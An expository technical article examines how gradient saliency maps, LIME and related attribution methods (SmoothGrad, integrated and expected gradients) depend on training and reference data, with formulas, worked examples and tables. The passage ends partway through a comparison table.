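# How Gradient Saliency Maps and LIME Depend on the Data Distribution

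## What saliency maps and LIME compute, and where data enter

Saliency maps and LIME are two methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, by how sensitive the model's output is to it. Gradient saliency maps compute these scores from the gradient, the slopes of the output with respect to the input. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complex one near the input and returns the simple model's weights. Both methods are defined using only a trained model and one input, but their explanations still partly depend on a dataset. The extent varies with the software, the kind of data and how people use the explanations.

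A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number. Each number in the list is a feature, such as a pixel's brightness, a patient's temperature, or a customer's wages. If a model sorts inputs into classes, explanations usually cover one class at a time, and f(x) is the score or probability of that class.

A local explanation describes the model's output at one input x, usually with one score per feature, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a population of inputs. The two can disagree and both be correct, since a feature that matters a great deal across a population may be irrelevant to one member. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that theoretical work usually assumes a distribution over inputs, while in practice a fixed dataset, such as a sample of the training data, stands in for it. Many problems with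 explanations arise from this substitution, because somebody has to choose the dataset.

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score that an image classifier gives to a class. They began with the easy case. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to a particular picture x₀ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion):

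f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where wⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ at x₀

The vector w is the gradient of f at x₀. To make the saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each wⱼ and placed it at the corresponding pixel. For colour images, they used the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. The computation takes one pass of back-propagation, which is also used to compute derivatives during training.

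For a photograph that the network labels "dog", the saliency map is an image of the same size, bright where a tiny change to a pixel would move the "dog" score most and dark where it would hardly move it. Ideally, the bright part lies on the dog. Simonyan and colleagues tested this roughly by deriving object outlines from their maps and entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-five error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was fully supervised. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, but much less than a purpose-built system extracts.

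### LIME

A gradient requires access to the inside of a differentiable model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for the case in which one can only feed inputs to a model and read off the outputs. Their procedure first rewrites x in a form that a person can follow, a string x′ of ones and zeros in which each position marks the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image. It then makes perturbed samples, artificial variants of the input with some of the words or patches missing, and runs f on every one. Finally it looks for a surrogate model g, simple enough to read, that imitates f on those samples. The explanation is the g that minimises

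L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed samples, where z is a sample in the form the model accepts and z′ is the same sample written as ones and zeros. The weight on each squared difference between f and g is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the sample and the input and σ is the kernel width. The weight shrinks as D grows, to about 0.37 at a distance of σ and below 0.02 at 2σ.

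Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g uses more than K words and to zero otherwise, which limits the explanation to K words. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME picks K features with the lasso, a standard selection method, and then fits their weights by least squares.

The LIME paper's introductory example is a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME returns a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can use the list to judge whether the prediction has a sensible basis.

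Both methods therefore produce a linear function that approximates f near x. The gradient describes f in an infinitely small neighbourhood of x, whereas someone has to choose the size and shape of LIME's neighbourhood. LIME fits its surrogate to artificial rows labelled with f's own outputs, so its objective contains no observed case except x and no true labels.

### Direct and indirect dependence

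Many other explanation methods include a dataset in their definition. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) reviewed the common ones and marked each expectation over a data distribution.

- Permutation importance compares the model's average error before and after someone shuffles the values of one feature. Both averages run over a dataset.
- Partial dependence fixes a feature at a value v in every row of a dataset and averages the predictions, E[f(X with Xⱼ = v)]. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve.
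- Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, start from the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, f(x) − E[f(X)], and divide it among the features.

Shapley values are local explanations, like the output of LIME, but they contain an average over other people's data. Woźnica and colleagues show how much the choice of those data can matter, using a model that predicts a footballer's market value from his attributes in the FIFA video game. They explain its valuation of one goalkeeper, Yuriy Lodygin, whose score for reflexes is 82. With all players as the reference data, reflexes make the largest positive contribution to his value, because outfield players have poor goalkeeping reflexes. With only goalkeepers as the reference, the contribution is still positive but smaller. With only the most highly valued goalkeepers, it is negative, because most of them score above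 82. All three results are correct for the same model and player, but only the last is of much use to a goalkeeper who wants to know what to work on.

Another of their examples concerns partial dependence. They took a heart disease classifier and altered the dataset while keeping each variable's distribution almost unchanged. The curve for one variable rose clearly with the original data but lost that trend with the altered data. An auditor who saw only the second curve would have come to a different view of the same classifier.

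For a linear model, the contrast with gradients is exact. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that if f is a weighted sum with weights βⱼ, and missing features are filled in from their overall distribution, feature j contributes βⱼ · (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). The gradient is βⱼ alone. Woźnica and colleagues give an example in which a credit score equals 5/3 · wages + 2/3 · savings. (Their printed figures list savings before wages, but the signs they report come out only if the two are swapped, so the calculation here assumes the printed order is a mistake.) The customer has wages of 40 and savings of 35. People who defaulted average 25 in wages and 40 in savings, and people who repaid average 75 and 60.

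| Explanation of the same customer | Wages | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value against defaulters | +25.0 | −3.3 |
| Shapley value against people who repaid | −58.3 | −16.7 |
| Gradient, whatever the reference data | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Wages go from the customer's main strength to his main weakness, but the gradient does not change. It is also the same for every other customer, rich or poor, because it leaves out the comparison. The gradient gives the change in the score per unit of wages. Explaining why this customer scored lower than the people who repaid requires data on those people.

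This is the sense in which Woźnica and colleagues write that "Not all explanation methods depend directly on the data distribution" and call gradient saliency maps and LIME "indirectly dependent". None of their four worked examples uses either method, and the only mechanism they mention is that people often combine local explanations into global ones. Their brief remark is sound as a classification of formulas, but they give no evidence about how much data matter to a gradient map or a LIME explanation.

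### Three routes

Data can reach the two methods in three ways:

- **Training.** The training data determine f, so even an explanation that matches f perfectly carries the peculiarities of the sample from which f was learned.
- **Neighbourhood.** A dataset may determine the points at which the explainer queries f, for example when it sets the range of LIME's perturbed samples or supplies the baseline, the comparison input that some gradient methods require.
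- **Pooling.** An analyst who averages or selects local explanations to describe the model as a whole has to do so over some dataset.

The original LIME paper includes an example of training data affecting an explanation through the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Among the words with the most weight was "Posting", which has no bearing on religion. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME correctly showed that the classifier relied on this accidental association in the dataset.

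Pooling local explanations over many inputs makes the result depend directly on the data. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) defines a global explanation as the expectation of local explanations over inputs from the data distribution. This definition applies whether or not the formula for the local explanation includes a dataset. For example, an average of gradient maps over a thousand photographs depends on the choice of photographs as directly as partial dependence depends on its dataset.

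Even for single explanations, the label *gradient-based* covers more than the plain gradient. Baniecki and colleagues list expected gradients, a method that averages gradients along paths between x and points drawn from a dataset, among the local explanations that rely on a data distribution. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) more cautiously describes methods as needing varying amounts of access. SHAP needs sampled data, and gradient methods often need the model's parameters. Fumagalli and colleagues replace the two-way division with a scale. To find out what f does without a feature, one has to replace that feature with a fixed baseline value, values from the data at large, or values from cases that resemble x in the remaining features. The influence of the data distribution grows in that order. LIME does not fully fit their scheme because it also relies on a measure of distance.

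LIME's software needs a dataset to explain predictions on tables but not on images. According to the package's documentation, the only required argument of the explainer for tables is training data, and it draws perturbed samples using the means, standard deviations and category frequencies of those data. The explainer for images has no such argument. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that the user can pass in a different dataset from the one that trained the model. For Lodygin, that could mean all players or only the best goalkeepers, and the LIME explanation of his price might well change with the choice, as the Shapley values did.

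## What LIME takes from the training data

LIME's explainer for tables requires a training set, which directly affects the explanation. Changing the training set can reverse the sign of a feature's weight even if the model and the input stay the same. The package's documentation and code show how the explainer uses the training set, and mathematicians have worked out the exact explanation it produces for some kinds of model.

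### The procedure for tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* sets out the algorithm as it stood in the public code in April 2022. For numeric columns, the default procedure runs as follows:

1. For each column, LIME computes the quartiles of the training set and cuts the column into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the rows. It records the mean and variance of the values in each bin.
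2. To make a perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for every column, each with the same probability.
3. Within the chosen bin, it draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with that bin's mean and variance, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. The model f returns its output for the finished row.
5. LIME rewrites the row as ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever the sample falls in the same bin as the input and a 0 elsewhere.
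6. A sample with k zeros gets the weight exp(−k/(2σ²)), where σ is the kernel width.
7. A weighted linear regression of the outputs on the ones and zeros gives one coefficient per column. These coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose the quartiles of age in a bank's data are 29, 41 and 54, and the customer is 47. A sample aged 50 gets a 1 for age and a sample aged 33 gets a 0. The coefficient for age then describes the effect of being between 41 and 54 compared with being in any other age bin, not the effect per year of age.

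LIME generates 5,000 perturbed samples by default, according to its documentation. Users can ask for ten bins per numerical column, supply their own bins, or let an algorithm choose the edges using the training labels, in which case the labels also affect the explanation. If the bins differ in size, LIME draws each one as often as it occurs in the training set (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). In a categorical column, such as occupation, LIME also draws each category at its training-set frequency, then marks whether it matches the input's category.

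For the third step, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a uniform draw within each bin, while both mathematical papers describe a truncated Gaussian. The difference is probably small for many models, because both draws stay within the same bin edges.

After the first step, LIME no longer needs the rows of the training set. With four bins, it keeps 13 numbers for each numeric column: five edges, four means and four variances. A user without training data can enter these numbers directly. They don't describe how the columns relate to one another, and LIME samples each column separately. If age and years of employment rise together in the data, the perturbed samples will still include 20-year-olds with 35 years of employment. Two training sets with the same column statistics therefore lead to the same explanations, apart from random noise, even if the columns are closely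 correlated in only one of them.

Sokol and Flach list LIME's quartile bins as a possible information leak, since anyone who receives an explanation containing "age between 41 and 54" learns two of the dataset's age quartiles.

### How local the neighbourhood is

The bins in the second step have nothing to do with the input, so only the weights make the fit local. According to the documentation, the default kernel width is 0.75 · √d for a table with d columns. A sample that differs from the input in every bin has k = d, and its weight is

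exp(−d / (2 · 0.5625 · d)) = exp(−0.889) ≈ 0.41

The number of columns cancels out, so the least similar sample possible counts 41% as much as a perfect match in any table. Published formulas differ. *Looking Deeper* writes the default width as √(0.75d), which would give 51%, and the kernel in the original LIME paper lacks the 2 in the exponent, which would give 17%.

With ten columns, about one in a million perturbed samples falls in the same bin as the input in every column, so a run of 5,000 samples will normally contain none. About 87% of the samples differ from the input in six to nine columns, and their weights all lie between 0.45 and 0.59.

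Each weight is a product of one factor per column, and LIME draws the columns independently, so the weighting has the same effect as changing the odds in the second step. It raises the share of the input's own bin from 25% to 26.7% in each column of a ten-column table, and to 45% in a table with a single column. Sokol and Flach observe that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood closer to global than local, and add that the weights counterbalance this. By these figures, the weights do so only slightly, except in tables with very few columns.

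A user can set a smaller width, but *Looking Deeper* recommends large ones and finds the default satisfactory. Steady coefficients need a wide neighbourhood. With a small width, only a few samples influence the fit, so the coefficients become noisy and the regression's built-in penalty shrinks them towards zero.

Other LIME software weights samples and bins features differently. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same explainer, sets the default kernel width to 25 regardless of the number of columns. With ten columns, the least similar sample then has a weight of 0.99, so the weighting has almost no effect. In R, the localModel package chooses its bins separately for each input, and the iml package does not use bins.

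LIME's own explainer can also run without bins. It then draws each numeric column from a normal distribution with the training column's standard deviation and, by default, its mean. An option centres the distribution on the input instead. With the default, if the input lies three standard deviations above the mean in some column, only about seven of the 5,000 samples will lie as high or higher in that column. Without bins, LIME's coefficients come close to gradients averaged over nearby points, but which points count as nearby still depends on the training set.

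### Text and images

None of this applies to text or images, for which LIME builds its samples from the input alone.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made to the input | New values drawn from column statistics | Words removed | Patches replaced by a fill colour |
| Default number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Default kernel width | 0.75 · √d | 25 | 0.25 |
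| Training data | Required | Not used | Not used |

For text, LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once by default. If word order matters to the classifier, the user can have LIME treat each position separately and replace the removed word with a placeholder. For images, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. LIME then replaces some of the superpixels in each sample.

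The documentation describes the image explainer poorly. The entry for the fill colour is just "TODO", and the general description repeats a sentence from the table explainer about the means and standard deviations of the training data, presumably a leftover.

LIME samples the same neighbourhood around a sentence or photograph whatever data the model learned from, but the training data still determine how the model responds to those samples. A photograph with a third of its patches painted over may resemble nothing in the training set, and the classifier may respond more to the painted patches than to the absence of the object they hide.

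### One input, three training sets

A model with one input column shows how much the reference data matter for tabular data. Let f(x) = x, and let LIME explain the output at x = 6. The regression has only one variable, which is 1 for samples in the input's bin and 0 for the rest. Its coefficient is the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it. The samples outside the bin all have the same weight, so the kernel width doesn't affect the coefficient. The values in the table are calculated without the regression's small penalty, using each bin's midpoint as its mean.

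| Training set | Bin edges | Mean of the input's bin | Average of the other bin means | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 4.67 | +1.33 |
| B | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 6 | 7.33 | −1.33 |
| C | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

The gradient is 1 in every case, but LIME's explanations for sets A and B give opposite signs to the same condition, x between 5 and 7. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which dataset produced it.

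The negative coefficients are correct as comparisons with other rows. In set C, a value of 6 is low, and most other rows would get a higher output. LIME's bar charts can be read either way, but reading the coefficients as advice on changing x is misleading, because raising x always raises this model's output.

Shapley values behave similarly. For this model they are +1, −1 and −3 with the three sets. The LIME coefficients are four thirds of these because LIME compares the input's quarter of the data with the other three quarters, while the Shapley value compares the input with all of the data, including its own quarter. The ratio is exact here because 6 happens to be the mean of its bin. The label "indirectly dependent" therefore does not fit LIME's default treatment of tables. If a linear model set Lodygin's price, the sign of LIME's coefficient for his reflexes would depend on which players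 the analyst had supplied.

### Exact results for large samples

LIME draws its samples at random, so its coefficients vary between runs. The main theorem in *Looking Deeper* shows that they settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, and gives a formula for those values. The formula looks complicated but rearranges to

βⱼ = E_π[f(x), given that xⱼ is in the input's bin] − E_π[f(x), given that xⱼ is in another bin]

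where E_π is the average over perturbed samples with the kernel weights applied. This is the one-column calculation again, now for any number of columns and almost any model. It resembles partial dependence, except that the averages run over artificial rows and not real ones.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The model's output must be bounded over the range of the training data, which is true of nearly every model in use.
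- The input must lie within that range in every column. The theorem does not cover a customer who is older than anyone in the training set.
- All the columns must be numeric, and LIME must keep all of them, whereas the package by default selects at most ten features for the explanation.
- The regression must have no penalty. The code does apply one, but with 5,000 samples and ordinary widths its effect is too small to see.

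The theorem's guarantee also requires more than 10¹⁶ samples for ten columns and four bins, so it doesn't cover a run that draws 5,000. The evidence that the formula is accurate at 5,000 samples comes from experiments. *Looking Deeper* reports 100 runs with default settings on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, in which the average coefficients agree closely with the formula's predictions.

#### Linear models

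If f is a weighted sum of the columns, LIME's coefficient for a column is the model's weight times a multiplier. The multiplier is the mean of the input's bin minus the average of the other bin means, as in the table above. *Looking Deeper* presents this proportionality as desirable because LIME recovers at least something of a model that is already interpretable. The property is weaker than it sounds because each column has its own multiplier, which depends on the spread of the training data and on where the input falls, and which can be negative. Ranking the columns by their LIME coefficients can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their weights in the model.

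The multiplier can also be zero. Suppose the training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input is just above 0. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the multiplier is 3.33. With five bins, the input is in the central bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however much weight the model gives to the column. *Looking Deeper* tested this on a linear model with ten columns, and changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

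#### Kernel width

Whether the kernel width can remove a feature from LIME's explanation of a linear model depends on how the code measures distance. In the default code it cannot, because the width drops out. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it can in their earlier analysis of a simplified algorithm, which drew each column from a single Gaussian and based the weights on the actual distance between sample and input. Their example model had ten columns and computed 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two active columns coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on both equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero while the first did not.

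For other models, the width matters in the default code too. *Looking Deeper* includes a kernel regressor trained on measurements of wine. This model predicts from an input's similarity to stored examples. As the width increases, the coefficient of one feature changes sign, so two users with different settings could disagree about whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

#### Unused features

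A column that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This holds for every model that meets the theorem's conditions, and *Looking Deeper* confirmed it with a wine model that ignored six of its columns. The result depends on LIME drawing each column separately, which makes an ignored column independent of the others in the perturbed samples. The model's average output is therefore the same whichever bin the ignored column's value falls in. Samples that kept the correlations in the data would be more realistic, but an ignored column could then get a nonzero coefficient because it is correlated with a column the model uses.

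#### Bins and their edges

The formula contains the input's bins but not its exact values, so two loan applicants who fall in the same quartile of every column get the same explanation, even if the model approves one and rejects the other. *Looking Deeper* tested this by explaining a second wine with different measurements in the same bins. The two sets of coefficients were indistinguishable from those of repeated runs on one wine. The surrogate therefore cannot match f at every input in a bin unless f is constant there, though narrower bins reduce the error.

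The explanation can jump at the edge of a bin. In the example with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, the multiplier is −3.33 just below 0 and +3.33 just above it. *Looking Deeper* suggests that these jumps may explain some of the instability other researchers have measured in LIME. The edges are quartiles of the training set, so adding or removing rows can also move them. An input near an edge can then fall into a different bin, and its explanation can change sign, even though the input and the model are the same.

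#### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the inputs into rectangular boxes and gives one output for each. *Looking Deeper* derives LIME's exact coefficients for these trees and for random forests built from them, and finds misleading results even in two dimensions.

Suppose a model with two input columns outputs 1 in one box of LIME's four-by-four grid and 0 everywhere else. For an input in that box, LIME's default settings give the first column a coefficient of 0.34. If the input moves to another bin of the second column while its first column stays the same, the model outputs 0 throughout the new box, but the first column still gets a coefficient of 0.22. The coefficient is the same whether the input moves by one bin or three, because LIME's distance counts how many columns differ, not by how much. The 0.22 is accurate as a comparison over the whole grid, since only samples with the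 first column in that bin can reach an output of 1, but it is wrong as a description of the model near the input.

*Looking Deeper* finds the same artefact with Gaussian kernel models, whose output is a smooth bump. It predicts less trouble in tables with many columns, because an input seldom lines up with a distant box in all but a few columns. It also suggests basing the weights on the actual values as well as the bins.

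## Averaging gradients over nearby points

The plain gradient has no bins or kernel width to choose, but it describes the model at only one point. In a deep network, the slope a tiny distance away can be quite different. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed this by moving a photograph gradually towards a copy with very faint random noise. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged, so each unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect the slopes of the whole network to vary smoothly.

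Saliency maps made from these slopes look speckled. SmoothGrad replaces the slope at x with the average slope at n noisy copies of x:

(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here ∇f is the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They preferred σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, the smoothed maps lay on the object more consistently than plain gradients did. This doesn't show that the smoothed maps are more faithful, because the scattered pixels in a speckled map may affect the network's output. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they only conjecture that the speckle comes from fluctuating slopes.

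For images, SmoothGrad needs no dataset, but its noisy copies may be unlike any real image. A black pixel is already at the bottom of its range, so half of its noisy values fall below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise in the map and reports that their share can be as high as 12.62%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that keeps every noisy copy within the valid range, so the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian.

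### The link with LIME

SmoothGrad averages slopes, whereas LIME fits a line to outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two give the same answer under certain conditions. They simplified LIME by removing the bins, the distance weights and the limit on the number of features, and they drew its perturbed samples from a Gaussian centred on x. Let a be a random point from that Gaussian, and let Σ be its covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Then

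E[∇f(a)] = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = w

The left side is SmoothGrad's expected output, and w is the list of weights in LIME's expected surrogate. The i-th entry of cov(a, f(a)) is the covariance between feature i and the model's output.

The first equality is Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables. With a single feature, the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x)/σ² · p(a), and integration by parts gives

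E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

The second equality comes from least squares. LIME finds the w and b that minimise E[(f(a) − w·a − b)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the corresponding condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)). This is the usual regression slope, covariance divided by variance, extended to many features.

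The least-squares half of the argument holds for any noise, but Stein's lemma requires Gaussian noise. If f(a) = a³ and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 around x = 0, the average slope is 1 while LIME's coefficient is 0.6. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts also requires a function without jumps. A decision tree is flat except where it jumps, so its average gradient is zero, but LIME's coefficients for it are generally nonzero.

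By default, LIME's package doesn't meet the conditions because it uses bins. Without bins it comes much closer, since multiplying a Gaussian density by LIME's exponential weights gives another Gaussian. But the samples are still centred on the training mean by default. For a table with ten columns, the default kernel width and distances measured in standard deviations, the weighted Gaussian is centred only 15% of the way from the training mean to x. Apart from the effect of the regression's small penalty, LIME then returns the average gradient around that point. For an unusual customer, this mostly describes how the model treats people close to the average. Centring the samples on the input removes this problem.

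Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small neural networks trained on simulated data, on records of 10,503 Polish companies and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. The two methods' explanations grew closer as the number of samples increased, and about 100 samples were enough for close agreement, far fewer than their theory requires. LIME converged more slowly than gradient averaging, which makes sense because each gradient contains a slope for every feature, while each LIME sample returns only one number. For a linear model with d features, one gradient gives all the weights exactly, but LIME needs at least d + 1 samples.

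Agarwal and colleagues first rescaled each column of the company and shopping data to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as is standard, so noise with σ = 1 corresponds to one standard deviation of each column. The width of the neighbourhood therefore depends on the data, although no dataset appears in the formula.

The theorem covers continuous features, identical Gaussian noise and an unweighted fit, and LIME as people usually run it shares none of these with SmoothGrad. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, therefore reads too much into the theorem when he takes it to suggest that the difference between perturbation and gradient methods is, on average, not meaningful.

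### Correlated noise

The covariance matrix Σ is a choice, and it affects the answer. Take the model f(a) = a₁² · a₂ and the input (1, 1). The gradient is (2a₁a₂, a₁²), which equals (2, 1) at the input. If the noise has variance σ² in both features and correlation ρ between them, the average gradient is

(2 + 2ρσ², 1 + σ²)

because E[a₁a₂] = 1 + ρσ² and E[a₁²] = 1 + σ².

| Noise around (1, 1) | First feature | Second feature |
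|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 2 | 1 |
| Variance 1, independent | 2 | 2 |
| Variance 1, correlation 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Variance 1, correlation −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

LIME gives the same numbers. When the features have a correlation of 0.5, their covariances with the output are 4 and 3.5, and multiplying these by Σ⁻¹ gives 3 and 2.

The model and the input are the same in every row, but depending on the row, the first feature matters twice as much as the second, equally as much, or half as much. When the two features tend to rise together, the product a₁a₂ is larger on average, and so is the slope for the first feature. SmoothGrad and most versions of LIME use independent noise. This assumes that nearby cases differ in each feature separately, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually change together. An analyst could estimate Σ from data to make the noise more realistic, but the explanation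 would then depend directly on those data.

Linear models are an exception. Their gradient is the same everywhere, so every choice of Σ gives back the model's own weights.

### Stability and locality

Averaging also limits how fast an explanation can change. Agarwal and colleagues give a Lipschitz bound, which means that if the input moves by some distance, the expected explanation moves by at most L times that distance. Their value is

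L = G / (2σ), where G is the largest size the gradient reaches anywhere

The printed constant is too small because the proof treats Pinsker's inequality as a bound on the total difference between two probability densities, when it bounds only half of that difference. The function f(a) = |a| is a counterexample. Its gradient never exceeds 1 in size, so the printed bound is 0.5/σ, but at zero the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ. The bound holds if the constant is doubled to G/σ. This correction doesn't affect the main point, because doubling the noise still halves the bound.

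For the same function, smoothing makes the gradient more stable but less accurate as a measure of the local slope. The plain gradient flips from −1 to +1 as the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, while the smoothed gradient with σ = 1 moves only from −0.08 to 0.08. At an input of 0.5, however, the model's slope is exactly 1 and the smoothed gradient is 0.38, because many of the samples fall on the other side of zero. The smoothed gradient therefore understates the effect of a small change at 0.5. Reducing σ to 0.1 corrects this, but the smoothed gradient then moves from −0.68 to 0.68 between inputs of −0.1 and 0.1.

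The bound describes the worst case, and a model whose gradients already vary smoothly needs little averaging. In the experiments on company data, explanations became stable with fewer samples when the noise variance was 0.01 than when it was 1. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the exact average, because wider noise makes that average harder to estimate from a limited number of samples.

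### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Smoothing over a small neighbourhood doesn't help if the model is flat throughout it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives only about 0.02 at this point, because only about 2% of its samples fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1.

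Their method, integrated gradients, measures change from a baseline x′. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies each average by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the result is 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

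This formula doesn't use a dataset either, but the analyst has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for every black pixel, so the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier relies on it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists blurred images, random pixels and the image farthest from the input among the alternatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients and points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms assume that the baseline has already been chosen, so they don't help the analyst choose it.

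The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. The table shows this for f(a) = a₁² · a₂, again at (1, 1), using two baselines where the model outputs zero.

| Baseline | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −1.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Each of these half the time | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

Both baselines meet the requirement of a near-zero score. Compared with (2, 0), the input has a lower first feature, which reduces the output, and a higher second feature, which increases it by more.

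### Expected gradients

The last row of the table is a small case of expected gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the method to avoid an arbitrary baseline. It draws many baselines from the training data and averages the integrated gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

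where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the training data.

This makes the attributions depend directly on the data. For a linear model, the formula reduces to the Shapley value from the credit example. The customer's wages would again count as a strength compared with defaulters and a weakness compared with people who repaid, even though the model is unchanged and the method uses only its gradients.

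Averaging over baselines doesn't always require data. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes drawing baselines from a Gaussian around x as a common choice. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines its reference as the model output with the greatest uncertainty, which avoids picking a reference input by hand.

A broad set of baselines is not always an improvement. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with analysts who want to know why one forecast differs from an earlier one. The natural baseline is the inputs to the earlier forecast. With a distribution of baselines, the scores explain the difference from an average reference forecast instead of from the earlier one.

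Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, but mostly by small margins. On one measure, for example, expected gradients scored 3.73 and integrated gradients 3.67, while plain gradients scored 0.10 and random attributions 0.03. The measures hide features by replacing them with averages, resampled values or imputed values from the data, which probably favours a method that also compares the input with the data.

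Software usually draws a limited number of baselines from the dataset at random, which also introduces sampling error. Baniecki and colleagues warn that this error can change the ranking of features. Reducing the relative error of such an average to 10% takes about 100 random points, and reducing it to 1% takes about 10,000. By choosing a subset that closely resembles the whole dataset, they often reached the same accuracy with a half to a third as many points.

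### When two methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods, including most of those above, as local function approximation. Each method finds the linear model g that minimises an expected loss over some neighbourhood of x:

g\* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], where ξ is random noise that determines the neighbourhood

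The loss ℓ compares either the outputs of f and g or their slopes. If ℓ is the squared difference in slopes, the average gradient gives the best weights because the average minimises squared error, and this average is what SmoothGrad computes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as σ shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
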